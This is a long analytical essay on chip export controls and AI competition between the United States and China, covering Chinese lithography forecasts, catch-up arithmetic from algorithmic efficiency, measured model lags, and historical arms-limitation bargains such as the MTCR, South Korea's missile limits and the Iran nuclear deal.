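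ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to bin.ua. Aishengna's target for 2027 is roughly 15% of that number, and less than half the rate at which China imported DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024. The new machines need more testing, and Reuters' source said they were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that a factory needs machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, and that a handful of early units is too few to show this.

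The Information reported that even these machines still rely on Japan for some critical parts, and that delays at local suppliers are holding back production this year. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coating that immersion printing uses, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Japan could therefore slow China's effort to replace foreign machines by refusing to supply parts or coatings.

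EUV is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a secure Shenzhen laboratory, including former ASML engineers, had used parts from older ASML machines to build a prototype that produces EUV light. Triolo thinks this is very likely true but says that industry observers have seen no independent proof. He also stresses that a factory needs much more than a light source, including extremely smooth mirrors, special coatings and nearly flawless masks (the plates that carry the pattern). The leading makers of mask-writing machines are IMS Nanofabrication, which the American chipmaker Intel owns, and Japan's NuFlare.

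### When Chinese machines might arrive

Forecasts for Chinese lithography run from 2027 to the late 2030s, and much of the spread comes from what each forecaster counts as success.

| Source | DUV | EUV | What it counts or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Mid-2030s | Late 2030s | Machines in large-scale commercial use; China moves at about ASML's pace |
| James, July 2026 | 2038 | None | A viable machine able to make 7 nm-class chips |
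| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | By 2030 | By 2030 | DUV entirely Chinese; EUV only "pre-commercial" |
| Reuters, December 2025 | None | Not before 2030 | A machine ready for volume production |
| Triolo's best case, early 2026 | None | 2027 | Limited production; a prototype has been in testing since early 2025 |

Low and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, base their dates for China on how long ASML took to get from each stage to the next. They chose ASML because it is the only company to have made EUV work and almost the only one to have succeeded with immersion DUV. They offer these dates as starting points, to be adjusted for state support, for what Chinese engineers can learn from ASML, and for China's weaker network of suppliers (ASML has 5,100).

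Patel's EUV forecast is closer to that of Low and colleagues than it first appears. In 2006 ASML shipped EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial, and commercial production with EUV began in 2019. If China had a pre-commercial machine in 2030 and needed the same thirteen years, it would reach commercial production in 2043, later than Low and colleagues expect. The DUV forecasts do differ, by roughly five years. Aishengna's start, a month after Low and colleagues' forecast, slightly favours Patel, but neither forecast was about making a few machines with Japanese parts.

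Triolo calls his best-case scenario speculative. It depends on SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker close to Huawei, having had a prototype since early 2025, and on the tests during 2026 having gone well. He bases it on unverified reports from industry observers. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, but he didn't specify at what. He also had a commercial interest in his customers' opinion of the alternatives.

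ASML was ready to ship EUV to China in about 2020. If Chinese factories bring home-built EUV into large-scale use between 2036 and 2039, the refusal to supply it will have delayed them by roughly 16 to 19 years, less the time they would have needed to learn to use a bought machine. In Triolo's best case, the delay would be about seven years. Even that is a long time in chipmaking, where TSMC went from 7 nm to 2 nm in about the same period.

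### Whether the controls backfired

CSIS argues that the controls have mainly sped up China's move to its own chips and tools. The state has put an estimated $150 billion into the industry since 2014. It aimed to make 70% of the chips China uses by the end of 2025, but reached about 30%. Before the controls, Chinese chip buyers did not want inferior local products, despite pressure from officials. After 2022, buyers who chose foreign chips risked losing their supply, and domestic toolmakers' market share rose quickly.

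Evidence from before 2022 gives this reading some support. The memory maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, after Washington had acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei but three years before it listed YMTC. By May 2021, according to CSIS, YMTC had 800 people working full time on replacing them. Triolo adds that the loss of American machines led to what one industry insider described to him as the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". YMTC and CXMT gave the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura years of experience in real factories that they could not otherwise have had so soon.

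The evidence is weaker on how much of the change the controls caused, because government funding and pressure increased over the same years. In 2024, for example, officials reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The gains in tools also came mostly at older generations of chip, where foreign machines are easier to get. Either fear of later bans or the new rule on domestic equipment may explain that. CSIS cites a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022 as an effect of the controls, but most of that fall must have had other causes, since the main rules only arrived that October.

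The opposing argument is that the controls still restrict what they were meant to restrict. They left SMIC dependent on DUV machines, which led to poor yields and small volumes. The Council on Foreign Relations says that Huawei has hit a ceiling. Somala and Bye find that export controls will constrain Huawei's most important ways of growing through 2030, although its chips will improve a great deal. CSIS accepts that the controls have limited China's access to the most advanced chips in the short term, but doubts that the advantage will last.

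Both arguments can be right. The controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers win customers, through the protection effect, and they also keep China's supply of AI chips small. Which effect matters more depends on when Chinese lithography arrives, because until then more domestic etching machines do little to raise the output of advanced chips. If Low and colleagues are right, the controls will keep China short of advanced chips for roughly another decade. If Patel is right about DUV, volumes at 7 nm could grow from 2030, though the chips would still be less advanced than those made with EUV.

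### Beijing turns down Nvidia

On the simple account of delay, a buyer who is offered the product again should take it. Washington tested this when it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much better chip than any Chinese company makes. TrendForce reported a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that three million H200s would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could make at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

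Beijing discouraged the purchases, telling companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and was planning to cap imports of advanced AI chips, according to CSIS. Officials had started steering companies towards domestic chips in 2025, after Washington blocked even the weaker H20. H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the second-quarter results Nvidia reported in 2026, according to ServerNews. Xu attributed this to the guaranteed supply of Chinese chips, even though they are less powerful.

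Companies that need the chips are less patient. Triolo expected ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek to want H200s while hedging with Chinese chips. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, DeepSeek, which makes some of China's best-known AI models, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in one data centre, but it and its rivals still rely largely on Nvidia for training. In November 2026 a House committee said that Washington had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters story listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Some of those chips may never be delivered, but if most are, Beijing will have discouraged purchases much less than its guidance suggested.

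Beijing's guidance still changes what a seller can expect from relaxing controls. Chinese producers have less reason to fear the return of foreign sellers when their own government can keep foreign products out for as long as it likes. Triolo argues that relaxing the controls on tools is now the only way Washington can hold back Chinese toolmakers, since factories would go back to better American machines. The factories probably would if officials let them, but officials already reject factory plans that lack Chinese equipment, and they have shown with the H200 that they will ask companies to do without a better foreign product.

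## Why controls on chips do not cap AI development

Chinese companies produce only a few per cent as much AI computing power as American ones, yet Chinese developers regularly release models that perform as well as the best American models did some months earlier. A model's ability depends on both how many chips its developer has and how well it uses them, and export controls restrict only the chips. Like the guidelines of the older regimes, the controls also set no limit on what the supplier countries build at home.

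### Getting more from the same chips

Training compute is the total number of calculations, counted in FLOP, that chips perform while a model learns. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and it rises as researchers find better methods and better data. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of what a developer can achieve:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

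A table from Epoch AI illustrates how much the second factor matters. It rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many standard tests into one number. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146 and took a fifth as much. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 model scores 142, so DeepSeek gained four points in six months with hardly any extra training compute.

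Export officials can block a shipment of chips, but they have much less control over training methods, many of which researchers publish or can work out from published work.

### How long catching up takes

Suppose a leader has just trained a model with r times the compute its rival can afford, and that both are equally efficient. Each year the rival multiplies its training compute by h and its efficiency by g. After t years its effective compute has grown by a factor of (h × g)ᵗ, and it reaches the leader's old level when that factor equals r. Solving for t gives:

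years to reach a level the leader has already passed = ln(r) / ln(h × g)

If a leader has ten times the compute of a rival that doubles its own every year, then r = 10 and h = 2. If efficiency triples each year, the rival needs ln(10) / ln(6) = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, it needs ln(10) / ln(12) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. The table gives these times in months for a wider range of assumptions.

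| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | r = 10, compute doubles yearly | r = 10, compute does not grow | r = 100, compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 22 |
| 20 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| 60 | 6 | 7 | 12 |

A chip embargo cannot cap AI development, because a rival whose compute does not grow at all still catches up with any fixed level of capability. Tighter controls also bring diminishing returns, because the time to catch up depends on the logarithm of the compute gap. Widening the gap from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles that time.

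A developer with a fixed budget can still buy more compute each year because hardware gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. A developer that doubles its compute every year must also raise its spending by about half each year and find someone willing to sell it the chips.

The formula gives the time a rival needs to reach a fixed level, but the leader will have advanced further by then. If the leader triples its compute each year while the rival doubles its own, a tenfold gap becomes about 34-fold after three years, and at g = 6 the lag grows from 11 months to 17. Controls that widen the compute gap can therefore keep a rival further behind, even though they cannot stop it from reaching each level in turn.

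### Why estimates of efficiency differ so widely

The most widely used value of g is 3, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a yearly gain of about 6, but with a range from 1 to 50.

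The range is wide because Ho and colleagues had to separate two causes of improvement, more compute and better methods. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they estimated k, the capability a model gains from a given proportional increase in compute alone, and Δb, the capability that better methods add each year at constant compute. The yearly efficiency gain is exp(Δb / k), or exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 with their average values. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the result.

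Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because models within a family share a training recipe. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of about 4. Llama 3.1 gives a lower k of 0.12 and a higher yearly gain of about 20, since better methods must explain more of the progress if extra compute helps less. The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

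*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, uses a different method. For each level of capability, it measures how fast the least compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of the results gives a gain of about 60× per year, and the median is 16×. The post forecasts a gain of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

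MIRI's figures fit the catch-up formula better because they measure the fall in training compute needed to match a level of capability already reached. They also include post-training, the later stages that refine a model, which the 2024 paper left out. But they are probably too high. Developers may have tuned newer models for the tests, and many newer models use more compute to answer each question, which training compute doesn't include. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors in 2025, agreed in a discussion of the post that 3 was too low for catching up.

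The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the exponential gains claimed by Epoch and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are too large, and it does not count some important changes in training as efficiency. As a check, it uses nanochat, a small public project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 at 1/600 of the cost. That is a drop of about 2.5-fold a year over the roughly seven years since GPT-2 came out, and part of it comes from cheaper hardware.

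Efficiency gains may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but perhaps only a 20-fold gain for very small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which reproduces the paper's main findings, 91% of the gains at large scale come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more as training runs grow. A developer with very few chips would therefore gain little from other people's methods. This is unlikely to hold back the leading Chinese companies, which train at more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but it could hold back smaller countries.

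A value between 6 and 20 seems reasonable for catching up. If the gap is tenfold and compute doubles every year, the lag would be 7 to 11 months.

### How far behind the models are

Published lags measure different things, though analysts often quote them as if they were the same. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several comparisons between closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Another Epoch AI comparison covers Chinese and American models of both kinds. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models, tested two Chinese open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using only hacking tasks.

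| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese with American models, overall | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight with closed models, overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, overall, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
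| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month figure for May 2026 measures the gap between open and closed models. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, but this is not quite the same as the gap between China and the United States. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Scores rise in jumps, so the same number of points can correspond to quite different numbers of months.

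On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, performed like the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. In one of these simulations, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than both GLM-5.2 and a model released seven months earlier that was not among the most capable of its time. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warns that its results support no conclusions about other abilities.

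Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. It concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's four-month gap would be closer to seven or eight months.

In May 2026 Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But AISI and its American counterpart found K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*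 reported. K3's general scores therefore did not show that Amodei was wrong about cyber capabilities.

All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level is a separate quantity, which is harder to estimate because it depends on future compute and talent.

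### What shortens the lag, and what chip shortages still cost

With a tenfold compute gap and g = 6, the formula gives a lag of 11 months, but several of the measured lags are between 4 and 7 months. Efficiency alone would have to rise about 26-fold a year to produce a lag of 7 months, and 500-fold to produce one of 4. A 26-fold rise is possible on MIRI's estimates, but a 500-fold rise is not credible, so something besides efficiency must be shortening the lag.

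Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Ho, examines how developers with less compute keep up, including by copying methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this pattern as a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others work out what it did.

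Ho doubts that copying favours poorer developers much, because richer ones can copy too and the copier still needs perhaps three months for a new training run. He thinks poorer developers gain more from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. This takes little data. Developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words), and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers.

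Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it. If it cuts the effective gap to threefold, the formula gives a lag of ln(3) / ln(12) years, or about 5 months, at g = 6, and about 7 months at g = 3. These results agree with the measured lags without requiring an extraordinary gain in efficiency. They don't prove that distillation is the cause, since a higher g would also fit.

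A smaller model can absorb only so much from a larger one. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, the largest scored 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%. American companies can also refuse access to their models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that in September 2025 Anthropic had barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

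Developers can also get more compute than the controls are meant to allow, by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. The November 2026 rule on renting came too late to affect any of these lags.

A shortage of chips still greatly hinders Chinese developers. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. AI companies, including MiniMax and Zhipu, spend most of their compute budgets on experiments rather than on the final training run. A company with fewer chips tests fewer ideas, so chip controls also indirectly slow efficiency gains. It also has to train smaller models and serve fewer users. Publishing a model's weights partly eases the limit on users, because customers then run the model on their own chips.

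Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. He may have said so to encourage the government to find more chips for companies like his, but he was also admitting weakness to customers and investors. Epoch's figures do not show a clear widening so far, though Ho expects the compute gap to grow in the near term as American companies finish data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars. He thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to close much of the capability gap over the next two or three years.

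### The countries that keep the chips

The chip rules do not limit the size of a training run in the United States or require a developer to test a model before building a larger one. The controls may even have helped American developers. AI chips have been scarce for most of the period, so a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling to China probably goes to an American or allied buyer instead.

American AI development kept advancing while the controls were in force. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best model went from 126 in March 2023 to 150 in August 2025 and 159 in April 2026. Epoch also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 24 times as much as GPT-4, although Epoch labels that estimate speculative. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on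 the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington intended this result. In its account, policymakers in 2021 and 2022 were at first concerned with the misuse of advanced AI in general, then focused on China. They came to want both slower progress in China and an American company to reach artificial general intelligence first. If that is right, the October 2022 controls were never meant to limit American development.

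### Whether the lead left time for caution

Amodei made a more hopeful case for the controls. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek's success made them more important than before. The next month, in an interview with Jordan Schneider (2025) in *ChinaTalk*, he accepted a common argument against regulating American AI companies, that China would overtake them if they slowed down. He proposed using export controls to create a lead, so that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making sure its own models were safe. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

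The plan needs a large lead, and the measured one is much smaller than two years. Epoch found that Chinese models lagged by 7 months on average and 14 at most. A leader that paused for six months with a seven-month lead would have about one month left. The pause might shrink the lead by somewhat less than six months, because rivals would have no new American methods or answers to copy. But the controls account for only part of the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers would face a threefold compute gap without the controls and a tenfold one with them. At g = 6 and h = 2, the controls add ln(10/3) / ln(12), or about six months, to the lag, which is just enough for the pause Amodei described.

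American developers do not appear to have used the lead that way, at least up to the middle of 2026. *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (Washington Technology, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Amodei backed export controls but supported only "a very loose set of requirements" at home, mainly about transparency and basic testing, so as not to slow innovation. Model releases did not slow. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in the month of the ChinaTalk interview, scores 142 on Epoch's index, 16 points above GPT-4, which was released nearly two years earlier. Fourteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's best model scored 17 points higher than it.

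Release dates are an imperfect test. A company could have spent part of its lead on safety research without delaying a product, and American developers might have taken more risks if Chinese companies had been closer behind. Amodei also never claimed that controls alone would make anyone cautious. By June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, and complained that policy moves very slowly. That was 16 months after the interview, more than twice the average lead.

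In a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic attributes America's lead in compute to innovation and export controls, and says the task now is largely to avoid squandering it. A company that sees the lead this way is likely to be reluctant to give up six months of it.

Competition among American companies makes the problem worse. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, a gap of roughly four months. An American company that stopped alone for six months would probably fall behind its American competitors before any Chinese company caught up. The United States could use its lead to proceed more cautiously only if a law or an agreement bound all of its leading developers at once, and export controls on chips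 do not restrict them.

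## Bargains that did limit one state's own programme

Several governments have agreed, without signing a treaty, to limit what they build at home. In each case described here, they got something in return, such as membership of the missile regime, American technology or relief from sanctions. Earlier refusals to sell often made these bargains possible, because a government that cannot buy something will give up more to be allowed to buy it.

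### The price of joining the missile regime

The MTCR Guidelines do not require members to give up missiles, but the United States has asked most applicants to do so. In its *Nonproliferation and Export Control Policy* (September 1993), the Clinton administration said it would support new members that subscribed to non-proliferation standards, enforced export controls and would "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". The MTCR admits members by consensus, so the United States could block any applicant.

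Later accounts differ on how strict the condition was. *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership* (Wagner, 2001) reports that Washington required every new member except nuclear-weapon states to forgo all missiles above the regime's export threshold of 500 kg and 300 km. *South Korea Extends Missile Range* (Davenport, 2012) describes a US practice of requesting this.

In return, new members got access to space technology. Until 1993 the United States had generally refused to export MTCR-controlled items even to other members (Bowen 1997, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*). Under the new policy, countries that joined could keep their civilian rockets and apply to buy American parts for them. Bowen compares this to the NPT, under which states give up nuclear weapons and keep civilian nuclear power. Several members of Congress objected that the policy would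 undermine American efforts to limit the spread of missiles, and some critics said the regime was becoming a "missile supermarket".

Argentina gave up its Condor II before Washington made this offer. The rocket was to have a range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina described it as a satellite launcher, but in July 1988 American intelligence revealed that the aim was to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. Western European companies were supplying the project, some of them from countries already in the MTCR.

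Argentina announced the end of Condor II in 1990. Bowen attributes this largely to the MTCR members' embargo and American diplomatic pressure. Washington also argued that a developing country could not recover the cost of building its own launcher, an argument it used successfully with Taiwan and South Korea. Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993, too early to benefit from the new policy, which would have let it keep a launcher.

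Brazil got better terms. The embargo had almost halted work on its satellite launcher, the VLS, by cutting off technology, expertise and investment. Brazil ended its military missile programmes, passed export-control laws and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995. It kept the VLS and could now apply to import parts for it from the countries that had imposed the embargo. Without the embargo, membership would have offered Brazil much less.

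South Africa joined in the same year, two years after ending its own launcher programme. Its government said it wanted to remove suspicions that it was building missiles, which would open the way to membership. It also said that a South African launcher could not compete commercially. The United States had imposed sanctions on the state arms company and pressed the government to stop. South Africa had also already dismantled its nuclear weapons, so it had less use for a long-range missile. Membership was probably only one of several reasons for the decision.

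Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, according to the Arms Control Association, and both became members in 1998. They were also about to join NATO, whose protection probably made the missiles easier to give up.

A Clinton administration official said the policy was meant to attract countries such as Brazil, Russia and South Africa, and perhaps India and Israel. Because the official named these five in advance, their later decisions are a fair test of the policy. Brazil and South Africa gave up their missile programmes. Russia joined in 1995 with its long-range arsenal intact, India joined in 2016 without giving up anything, and Israel follows the export guidelines but has not joined. These last three had nuclear weapons to deliver and the first two did not, so the offer worked on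 the governments with the least military need for long-range missiles.

Ukraine won an exception by refusing to give up the Scud missiles it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Washington wanted them destroyed, and reports in December 1996 that Ukrainian organisations had been involved in a deal to sell missiles to Libya added to its concern. Kyiv also refused to give up its right to make new missiles with ranges of 300 to 500 km, and it wanted to join the Missile Technology Control Regime on the same terms as Russia. In 1998 the United States let it join and keep the Scuds.

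The MTCR has no inspectors to check whether a new member keeps its promise, so other governments have to rely on their own intelligence. The United States has the most leverage before a country joins. Afterwards it can still refuse exports or impose sanctions, but it cannot expel a member on its own.

The United States has since weakened its side of the bargain. *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* (Van Diepen, 2025) reports that the 1993 policy was not to encourage members' own military missile programmes unless Washington had supported them before 1987, which in practice meant helping only the British and French programmes. In January 2025 the Biden administration decided to "facilitate support" for Category I missiles in certain partner countries. It kept its general policy of not supporting such missiles in countries outside the MTCR, according to the White House's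 *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025).

Membership of the MTCR may now help a country build the long-range missiles it once had to give up to join. Van Diepen, a former American non-proliferation official, warned that other exporters could claim the same freedom to help their own friends, including adversaries of the United States.

### Forty-two years of limits on South Korean missiles

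Eight years before the MTCR was formed, South Korea accepted a stricter limit on its missiles than the MTCR later set. Its defence research agency developed the country's first ballistic missile, the Baekgom, in the late 1970s. Washington feared that Seoul wanted missiles to carry nuclear weapons, which South Korea had tried to develop until the mid-1970s.

The United States sent a letter demanding that South Korea stop its missile work, according to the journalist Kim Bong-su in *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?*. In 1979 South Korea's defence minister promised not to develop missiles with a range above 180 km or a warhead heavier than 500 kg. The text of that promise was still classified when the limits ended, according to Sang-Min Kim (2021) in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*.

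In return, South Korea got American components and technology for missiles within the limit. Kim Bong-su puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he describes the minister's promise, and reports that a South Korean paper on the limits called them a humiliation. South Korea relied on American troops for its defence, so it could hardly have ignored the demand, but the technology made it easier to accept.

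The two governments loosened the limits four times before ending them:

| Date | Maximum range | Maximum payload | What led to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | South Korea had developed its first ballistic missile |
| January 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | North Korea's missiles had improved, and Seoul wanted to join the MTCR |
| October 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship and shelled an island in 2010 |
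| 2017 | 800 km | None | North Korea had carried out its sixth nuclear test |
| July 2020 | 800 km | None | Seoul wanted solid-fuel space rockets to launch surveillance satellites |
| May 2021 | None | None | The two presidents agreed to end the limits |

Seoul asked for the first change in 1995, when the limit kept much of North Korea out of range, and the negotiations took more than five years. According to the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, Seoul wanted to join the MTCR partly to gain some independence from Washington over missiles and partly to get rocket technology from other members. Under the 2001 agreement, South Korea could build missiles up to the MTCR threshold, and the United States supported its membership. South Korea became the 33rd member on 26 March 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korea Joins MTCR* (2001).

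It is unclear how Washington checked compliance, because the terms were secret. Bowen reports that in the 1990s American negotiators wanted full transparency in South Korea's missile programme and that Seoul had not agreed. In 1999 press reports claimed that South Korea was developing missiles that broke the 1979 limit. Officials of both countries strongly denied this.

The best public evidence that the limits worked is that South Korea's known advances came after the two governments relaxed the limits. South Korea tested a 500 km missile in 2015, three years after the range limit rose to 800 km, and publicised an 800 km missile in 2017. After the payload limit ended that year, it developed the Hyunmoo-4, which reportedly carries a 2,000 kg warhead over the same distance. South Korea could have broken the limits in secret, but it repeatedly asked Washington for permission to go further.

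The Hyunmoo-4 also undermined the 800 km range limit, which was still in force. A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so a range limit does little without a payload limit. The Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) estimates that the Hyunmoo-4 would fly more than 1,000 km with half its reported payload. After 2017, South Korea could therefore develop missiles capable of flying much further than 800 km without breaking the limit.

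The limits also held back South Korea's space programme. From 2001 they restricted solid-fuel motors in civilian rockets, because militaries prefer solid fuel for missiles. As a result, South Korea used liquid fuel in all three stages of its Nuri rocket. Kim Bong-su says the limits were a major reason engineers had to design the country's first lunar orbiter to weigh only 550 kg. It ended up weighing 678 kg, and South Korea had to pay SpaceX more to launch it.

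The limits ended because Washington's main reason for wanting them had weakened. In 1979 North Korea had not yet test-flown a Scud, and the United States was more worried about a South Korean nuclear weapon. By 2021 North Korea had nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and a better-armed South Korea was useful to Washington. Presidents Joe Biden and Moon Jae-in announced the end of the limits on 21 May 2021, 42 years after South Korea accepted them. South Korea did not have to break its promise or leave the alliance.

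After the 2012 agreement loosened the limits on South Korea's missiles, North Korea accused the United States of having dropped its pretence of opposing missile proliferation. Michael Elleman, a missile expert and former UN inspector, called the damage to the MTCR "troublesome" but warned against overestimating it. The State Department replied that the agreement did not affect South Korea's commitments as an MTCR member, which concern exports.

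### The limits Iran accepted in 2015

Iran agreed to much more detailed limits in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the nuclear deal it reached in Vienna with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The text calls Iran's commitments "voluntary measures", and President Barack Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. The parties also said that the deal set no precedent for other countries.

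Iran agreed to keep no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, installed for enrichment at its Natanz plant for ten years. Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, an underground site, but could not enrich uranium. Iran therefore had to remove roughly two-thirds of its 19,000 centrifuges. For 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to that level.

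The deal also restricted research and manufacturing inside Iran. For ten years, Iranian engineers could do enrichment research with uranium on only four newer types of centrifuge, and this research could not add to the country's stock of enriched uranium. Iran agreed not to build other centrifuges except as the deal allowed.

IAEA inspectors checked Iran's compliance. They could monitor its output of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its stocks of key centrifuge parts for 20. They also used electronic seals and instruments that continuously measured enrichment levels. The deal included a procedure for resolving disputes over access.

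In return, Iran got relief from sanctions on its banks, oil sales, shipping and much of its other trade. The United States and the European Union agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out its first steps, and the IAEA confirmed this in January 2016.

The negotiators also set a penalty for Iran if it broke the deal. A government that believed another party was not complying could start a dispute procedure lasting about 35 days. If that did not settle the matter, it could notify the UN Security Council, which had 30 days to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If the Council did not pass a resolution to do so, the old UN sanctions came back. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore them by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not prevent it. Iran had no similar way to punish the other side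 except to stop complying, which it had said in advance it would do if sanctions returned.

IAEA inspectors confirmed in their regular reports that Iran kept to the deal's limits on enrichment and its stock of enriched uranium until 2019. It stayed within them for about a year after the United States withdrew in 2018, perhaps hoping that European governments could preserve some of the economic benefits. In 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions under the deal it had left, but the UN Secretariat declined to act, as Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, recalled in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025).

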